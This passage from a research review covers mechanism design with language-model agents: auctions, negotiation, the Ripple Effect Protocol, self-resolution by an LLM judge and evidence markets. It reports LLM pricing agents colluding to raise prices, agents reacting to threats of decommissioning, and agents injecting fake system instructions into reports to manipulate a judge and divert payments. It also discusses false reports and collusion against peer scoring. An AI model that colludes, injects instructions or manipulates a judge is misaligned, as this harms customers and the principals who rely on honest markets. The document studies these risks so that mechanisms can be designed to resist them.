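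The average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613. They probably lost some sales by asking too much. The ranges of uncertainty overlap widely, so the experiment shows that the channel encouraged attempts to collude, but it does not show that those attempts raised profits.

The sellers' instructions had a larger effect on prices. Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the chief executive that threatened to decommission agents with poor margins, and the average price rose to $96.26. Without the threat, a warning that someone was monitoring the messages for collusion lowered the average to $86.24. With both, it was $96.16, so the warning had almost no effect on agents that had also been threatened.

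Preventing agents from communicating may not stop them from colluding either. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods and could not write to each other. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and was told to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that it should collude. Prices still settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could increase its profit in a single period by changing only its own price.

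Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices, and to profits close to those of a monopolist. Agents given the first version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and continued from there. The agents then set higher prices.

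The main result also held for GPT-5.2, and agents behaved similarly in first-price auctions. In repeated markets like these, agents can communicate through prices, since each sees whether a price cut has drawn a response. Agents in a single sealed auction have no past prices to respond to, so the finding is weak evidence about that case.

### Trades that no bid describes

A ban on conversation would also prevent the agents from finding some better arrangements. In the departments' auction, the values for Z added up to 17 thousand pounds, of which security contributed 5. Suppose Z would keep the data on its own servers for an extra 2 thousand, and that this would raise security's value for Z to 9. The total would be 21 before the extra cost and 19 after it, better than any supplier on the original list. The departments can't reach this arrangement through an auction over X, Y and Z, because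 the form has no column for it. Security also can't use the form to offer to pay the extra 2 thousand if sales will accept a later start.

Agents can find such terms by asking. Farrell and Rabin, two economists who wrote about cheap talk, suspected that people share most information without using costly signals or prices. Sharing is easiest to sustain where interests overlap. Security and sales both gain from the change to Z's servers, so security has good reason to mention it, even if it would rather not reveal how much it would pay.

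Liang and Xu measured the effect of talk by rerunning their 2,160 main negotiations with numeric offers only. Without messages, the agents reached a deal in 96.4% of cases instead of 98.9%, captured 92.8% of the surplus instead of 95.4%, and took slightly longer. The gain from talk is modest, but a contract in this game has only two terms, a quantity and a payment, so there were no overlooked options to discover. Some principals would have done better without talk. When GPT-5-mini negotiated with itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% without messages.

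In the simulated marketplace, agents had to ask businesses about prices and amenities. Even with an imperfect search tool, agents using the commercial models did better for customers than a rule that always bought the cheapest matching meal or service without knowing the amenities. When the search supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Bansal and colleagues did not test the agents without conversation, so the comparison shows that having the information helped, but not whether conversation itself did.

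*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) provides only weak evidence for the opposite. Two models always reached agreement when they had to follow a structured protocol, compared with about 97% and 93.3% of the time in free dialogue. With 30 trials per condition, those gaps amount to one failed negotiation for one model and two for the other.

Agents can also combine free text with a fixed form. Liang and Xu's agents argued in prose but entered each quantity and payment in separate fields, so a program could check the terms without interpreting the argument. This left less room for misunderstanding, but in four contracts GPT-4o-mini still entered the price of a single unit in the field for the total payment.

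## Mechanisms built to take natural language

Liang and Xu's agents could argue in prose, but only the quantity and payment they entered in the form counted. Other designs let the prose affect the outcome directly. The definition of a mechanism allows this, but it is hard to specify a rule that turns paragraphs into an outcome, and hard to prove guarantees about it. In practice the rule includes a language model, so a guarantee has to cover how the model interprets the text as well as the participants' incentives.

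### One round of the Ripple Effect Protocol

Chopra and colleagues designed the Ripple Effect Protocol as an alternative to the classical mechanisms they criticised. Each agent sends its decision and a sensitivity, a statement of how the decision would change if some condition changed. The security agent might choose Y and add a statement that an ordinary ballot has no space for: "If Z kept our data on its own servers, we would take Z."

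Agents exchange messages only with their neighbours in a network. Each agent also keeps a few coordination variables, written θ, which guide its next decision. A round has four steps, the last of them optional:

1. The agent receives a decision and a sensitivity from each neighbour.
2. Using its variables and its private constraints, it makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity.
3. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities and updates the agent's variables.
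4. If the whole group has to settle on one proposal, the protocol takes the median of all the agents' values for each variable.

The update in the third step is

θᵢ(t + 1) = θᵢ(t) + Agg(sensitivities of i's neighbours in round t),

where Agg is either a numeric rule, such as a weighted average, or a language model.

In Chopra and colleagues' example, an agent in a supply chain orders 120 units. As its sensitivity, the agent states that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if upstream capacity improved. The protocol turns such statements into changes in two variables, a target inventory and an order adjustment factor. Suppose a wholesaler's two neighbours would raise their orders by 15 and 9 units if demand rose by 10%. A numeric rule could average these to get 12, but it couldn't use a remark that the rise in demand looks temporary. A language model could respond to that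 remark by raising the target inventory less.

With either version of Agg, the variables in this example are numbers, so the protocol accepts language but condenses it into numbers before it affects anyone's decision. When the group must agree, the protocol combines the results with a median, one of the classical rules. Chopra and colleagues don't prove that the variables converge or that agents do best by sending honest sensitivities.

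### The supply chain, the fishery and the film

Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol in three simulations. In the comparison groups, agents sent their decisions with free-form reasons but no sensitivities.

The supply chain came from the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each see only their own stock and their immediate neighbour's orders. Deliveries take time, so a small rise in customer demand can lead to ever larger orders further up the chain. Customer demand doubled in the fourth of 20 rounds. With the protocol, the chain's total cost was $4,251, which was 41.8% lower than the comparison group's $7,300, and orders stabilised within three or four rounds instead of ten or more.

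With numeric sensitivities, the cost was $4,680. Exchanging numbers alone therefore produced $2,620 of the $3,049 saving, or 86%. Textual sensitivities can account for at most the remaining $429, which could be due to chance, since each configuration had only three to five trials. The comparison group also exchanged messages in ordinary prose, but did much worse than the agents that exchanged numeric sensitivities. The experiment supports having agents tell each other how their decisions would change, but provides little evidence that they need to do so in words.

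*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) gives $2,619 as the cost a central controller with full information could achieve. If that figure uses the same costs as the original experiment, the protocol closed about 65% of the gap between the comparison group's cost and the controller's.

The fishery had twelve companies, each trying to maximise profit from the same waters. Over eight seasons, a sustainability index was 25.2% higher with the protocol, and the companies avoided the comparison group's 2.5% loss. But the protocol only delayed the collapse of the fish stock, keeping it above the critical threshold for two more seasons. The reported results also don't match the described experimental set-up, which has five to eight companies and 20 rounds.

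Chopra later reported a more favourable run with six companies over 35 rounds. Both groups first reduced the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. In the group with the protocol, the stock recovered to 701 and total profits were $44,100. In the comparison group, the stock remained at 29 and total profits were $25,324. The article doesn't state how many times the game was run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

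In the third simulation, 20 agents with different budgets and timetables had to agree on a time and a ticket price for a film. With the protocol, 70% to 75% of agents reached agreement, after four rounds in a fully connected network and nine in the sparsest one. Agreement in the comparison group never exceeded 35%. Chopra and colleagues state that both groups used the same consensus rule, but they also describe the comparison group as having no mechanism to align the whole network. If only the protocol's group had the median step, that step could account for much of the difference. The median step also collects a value from every agent, so it is less surprising that the protocol's group coped with missing links.

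All the agents in the original experiments ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The much newer models Gao tested usually converged just by reading one another's explanations, so current models may gain less from the protocol.

The paper's experiments also didn't include a vote or an auction as an alternative, so they don't test its criticism of classical mechanisms. The film group could have approved or rejected each of a dozen combinations of time and price, and the fishing companies could have bid for a limited number of permits. Either comparison would have shown whether sensitivities improve on a classical mechanism, and not only on unstructured conversation.

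### False sensitivities

A sensitivity is cheap talk, so a company in the fishery could write that it will hold back if the others do, and then send out every boat. Chopra and colleagues assume that agents are cooperative and leave false sensitivities to future work. The fishing companies had competing goals, but the experiment didn't test what happens when one deliberately misleads the others.

The median step offers less protection than it appears to. A median resists false reports when each participant can change only its own value, but in this protocol a participant's sensitivity also changes its neighbours' values. In the earlier example of contract lengths of 12, 24 and 36 months, security couldn't raise the median by inflating its own 36. Here it could raise the median to 30 by sending sales an exaggerated sensitivity that moves the sales agent's value from 24 to 30.

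The protocol would also need something other than a median for the departments' main decision, because X, Y and Z don't lie on a line that all three agents accept. The security agent's statement about Z's servers would still be useful, because the other agents would learn from it which change to Z would win the security agent's support.

### A model that reads reports and sets payments

In *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024), agents submit reports in free prose, and a language model reads them, selects the outcome and sets each agent's payment. Della Penna calls this self-resolution because the mechanism settles the payments from the reports without waiting for an outside event.

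Written reports can combine information that prices miss. Suppose Z's software uses one of two file formats, the company's laptops can read only one, and every combination is equally likely. The security agent knows Z's format and the sales agent knows which format the laptops can read. Each still puts the chance of a match at 50%. In a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, neither would have a reason to move the price from 50%. But if each agent writes down the format it knows about, any reader can tell whether they match. A form with a field for each format would also work, provided its designer had realised that formats would matter.

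Self-resolution makes honest reports optimal and produces an efficient outcome if two conditions hold. The first is that the model is a good enough world model, meaning that the outcome it selects after reading the reports achieves at least a set share of the best possible value. The second is that the agents' information overlaps so much that the others' reports already cover what any one agent knows. Della Penna himself calls both conditions strong.

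The first condition can hold for one subject and fail for another. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a system from Chainlink Labs in which one language model decides how prediction markets should pay out. The system was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of questions about politics and cryptocurrency. At 85% accuracy, the wrong people would be rewarded on about one question in seven, even if every report were honest. The question of whether supplier X will survive for three years is probably more like a political question than a sports question.

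*SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that such a model may also repeat false statements from its training data. The survey adds that feedback loops could arise if AI systems write the news, trade on it and use it to settle the markets.

The second condition fails if only the security agent has inspected Z's systems. If that agent prefers Y, it can falsely report that Z is unsafe, and the model has no other report to check this against. With three independent inspectors, two honest ones could contradict a false report from the third.

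Reports can still be useful without the overlap. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies biased senders who hold independent information, so none can verify another's report. A receiver who must accept or reject a proposal can benefit from having the information divided among the senders. But this approach relies on very large groups of senders, and the company has three departments.

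### Reports written for the judge

Self-resolution uses the same model to read an agent's report and to set the agent's pay, so an agent may profit from influencing the model. The crudest method is to include instructions to the model in the report, like the fake system instructions that diverted payments in Bansal and colleagues' marketplace. Changing the order or layout may also alter a model's decision without adding information. Research has found that language models favour text they recognise as their own, so an agent that runs on the same model as the judge could gain an advantage without trying.

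In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) proposes separating the decision from the payment, a design he calls settlement factorization. A report may influence what the company does, but it should not directly influence the label that determines its author's pay. The label is the result used to score the advice, such as whether an audit found the data safe after a year.

The mechanism first extracts the claims, forecasts and sources from each report into an official record. The decision can use all the records. For each adviser, the mechanism then obtains a label from evidence that the adviser didn't write, such as tests, audits or other advisers' reports. The written explanation is derived from the recorded decision, so it can't introduce a different verdict.

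Suppose the security agent warns that Z's subcontractor will probably lose records within a year. The company can then demand safeguards or choose another supplier. When it later pays the agent for its advice, it should base the payment on an outside audit rather than a language model's judgment of the warning. Using separate prompts to the same model for the company's response and the payment doesn't make the payment independent of what the agent wrote if the second prompt includes the warning or a summary by the agent.

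The auditor can audit Z only if the company chooses Z. If the security agent's warning leads the company to choose Y, nobody will find out how Z would have performed. The agent can therefore affect which predictions anyone can check, even if it can't influence the auditor. Della Penna relies on earlier research for ways around this, such as sometimes choosing at random or scoring advice against a substitute measure. Settlement factorization only protects an existing honest scoring system from interference.

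### How much influence honesty can survive

In practice, some influence on the label will remain. Della Penna's condition for honest advice uses four quantities:

- γ is the smallest amount by which honest advice earns more than dishonest advice, in expected payment, when the label is free of the adviser's influence.
- D is the most the adviser could gain outside the payment by steering the decision, for example by getting the supplier it prefers.
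- L is the most the payment can change when the label changes. If payments range from 0 to 1, L is 1.
- ε is the leakage, the largest difference between the probabilities that the actual process and the influence-free one give to any set of labels. For a yes-or-no label, it is the difference in the chance of "yes".

Honest advice is the adviser's best choice, given that the others are honest, if

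γ > D + 2Lε.

With D = 0.1, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the right side is 0.1 + 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.2. If γ is 0.25, honesty is still better by at least 0.05. If γ is 0.15, the guarantee no longer applies, although a dishonest adviser may still not find a profitable lie.

The factor of 2 arises because leakage can lower the expected payment for honesty by up to Lε and raise the expected payment for a lie by the same amount. Suppose a project is equally likely to succeed or fail, but the judge records a success 55% of the time. An adviser that puts the chance of success above 50% earns 1 if the label is "success", and any other adviser earns 1 if the label is "failure". An honest adviser reports 50% and earns 0.45 on average, while one that exaggerates the chance of success earns 0.55. The difference of 0.10 is exactly 2Lε, so no smaller penalty would cover every case.

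Larger payments can outweigh an outside interest but can't compensate for too much leakage. If the company multiplies all payments by c, the condition becomes

c(γ − 2Lε) > D.

With γ = 0.15 and the other values unchanged, c must exceed 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, so the company must more than double the payments. If γ were 0.08, the term in brackets would be negative and no multiple would work, because a larger payment also increases the gain from influencing the judge.

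Random audits are an alternative. If the company uses the influence-free label with probability p and the ordinary judge otherwise, leakage falls to (1 − p)ε. With γ = 0.15, honesty is guaranteed if p exceeds one half. The adviser must not be able to influence whether an audit takes place, or it could lie when an audit was unlikely.

### When many agents know the same thing

The overlap that self-resolution requires also reduces each agent's effect on the outcome. Della Penna shows this with a version of the file-format problem in which k agents observe each of the two facts. The mechanism takes the majority report on each fact and then checks whether the two match. A false report can change the result only when the other k − 1 reports on that fact are evenly split, which becomes very unlikely as k grows.

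If payments depend only on the shared result and the true answer, the advantage of honesty shrinks too. The alternative is to score each report against the majority of the other reports on the same fact. For agents that are each right 80% of the time and payments between 0 and 1, his formulas give:

| Agents observing each fact | Upper limit on the advantage of honesty, shared result | Advantage of honesty, scored against the others |
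|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| 21 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

This is a strong argument for separating the label from the shared decision, but agents scored against one another could earn more by colluding than by reporting honestly. With eleven honest observers per fact, each report matches the others' majority about 79% of the time. If all eleven agreed to write "format 1" without looking, they would match every time. Della Penna lists collusion and shared errors among the risks of such labels. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake without colluding, and the mechanism would reward them for it.

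### Proofs and missing measurements

Della Penna also proves that any payment process can be described in these terms, even one designed without a separate label. He reruns the process with the adviser's report replaced by a random draw from a distribution chosen in advance. The resulting label can't depend on the real report, so it can serve as the influence-free reference. The leakage measured against it is at most twice the smallest leakage any reference could give. He compares this result to the revelation principle because it puts every mechanism into one standard form without loss of generality.

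Swapping one report for another can reveal influence on the label, but when labels are complex, no practical number of such tests can prove that leakage is small. The designer can limit leakage by construction with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that replacing one report changes the probability of any label by at most a factor of e^δ. This guarantees a leakage of no more than 1 − e^(−δ), so a δ of 0.051 keeps ε below 0.05. The added randomness also makes the label less informative, which can reduce γ. The reference here is the same judge with the adviser's report removed, so a judge that is wrong whatever the adviser writes would still pass.

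Checks that seem harmless separately can leak information when combined. Suppose one check returns a random 0 or 1, and a second returns the same digit if the adviser's report was honest and the opposite digit if it was dishonest. Each result looks random on its own, but comparing the two reveals whether the adviser lied. The designer therefore has to make the checks independent or limit how much they leak together.

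Della Penna proves the bound, its worst case, the effect of audits and the results on overlapping information. It remains a conjecture that every language mechanism meeting certain robustness conditions can be rebuilt in his form with nearly the same decisions, payments and explanations. He proposes four experiments but reports no results, and he gives no measured values of γ, D or ε for a real judge, so the value of 0.05 used above is only an illustration. The theory also does not cover advisers who collude, or one adviser who controls several accounts and supplies the "independent" reports for its own label.

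### Paying for evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more structured design in which traders submit probabilities, evidence or both. The design extends a standard prediction market that rewards a trader for improving on the previous trader's probability. If the previous trader gave the eventual outcome a probability of q and the new trader gives it r, the new trader receives β log r − β log q, where β sets the size of the stakes. In the extended design, β falls as good evidence accumulates, so a trader can earn money by contributing evidence alone.

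Suppose there are two possible outcomes, the market gives each 50%, and a new piece of evidence lowers β from 100 to 90. A trader who submits it and leaves the probability at 50% receives

90 log 0.5 − 100 log 0.5 = 6.93,

using natural logarithms, whichever outcome occurs. If the market and the trader already put one outcome at 95%, the same contribution would earn only about 2 on average. Evidence therefore pays best while the question is still uncertain. The operator's total loss can't exceed 100 log 2, or about 69.

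When an outside event settles the market, traders do best by reporting honest probabilities and disclosing all their evidence. When there is no such event, the market settles on the evidence itself, drawing the winning outcome at random after K pieces have arrived, with better-supported outcomes more likely to win. A temperature, τ, controls how strongly the draw favours them. Traders may then try to influence the result by withholding evidence, but Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader with m pieces can shift its own probabilities for the result by at most m/(τK) in total.

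A high temperature gives better protection but makes the draw less informative. Suppose the aim is to find which of two language models is better at some task, and the evidence is 100 test questions. One model answers 80% correctly and the other 30%. A trader holds 10 of the questions. With τ = 1, withholding them can shift the trader's probabilities by at most 0.1 in total, but the better model wins the draw only 62% of the time. With τ = 10, the limit falls to 0.01, and the better model wins 51% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can ignore the draw and examine the evidence directly, which is reasonable if the payments have persuaded traders to disclose it.

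These proofs assume that traders may withhold evidence but not invent or alter it. To verify the evidence, Hossain and colleagues propose a language-model judge whose decisions traders can dispute by staking money. The market's guarantees therefore depend on how the judge interprets text. Della Penna's question about leakage also applies here, since a trader's evidence could influence the judge that values it.

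### Work from the 2026 workshop

EC'26's *Workshops* (2026) lists a half-day workshop on mechanism design with language models, scheduled for 6 July 2026 at the EC conference on economics and computation. Della Penna's list of accepted posters includes one on allocating tasks among agents that describe their own skills in text, one on AI judges that resist manipulation, and one on advertising in generated text. Several of the manuscripts weren't public when he wrote, so he cites their titles without assessing their results.

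He also cites a 2026 experiment by Galanis in which language-model agents trading in prediction markets became worse at combining their information as its structure grew more complex. One of Della Penna's proposed experiments would give agents the same private information and compare such a market with written reports containing forecasts, reasons and evidence, to test whether prose helps in cases like the two file formats, where nothing about what an agent knows can be inferred from its probability.
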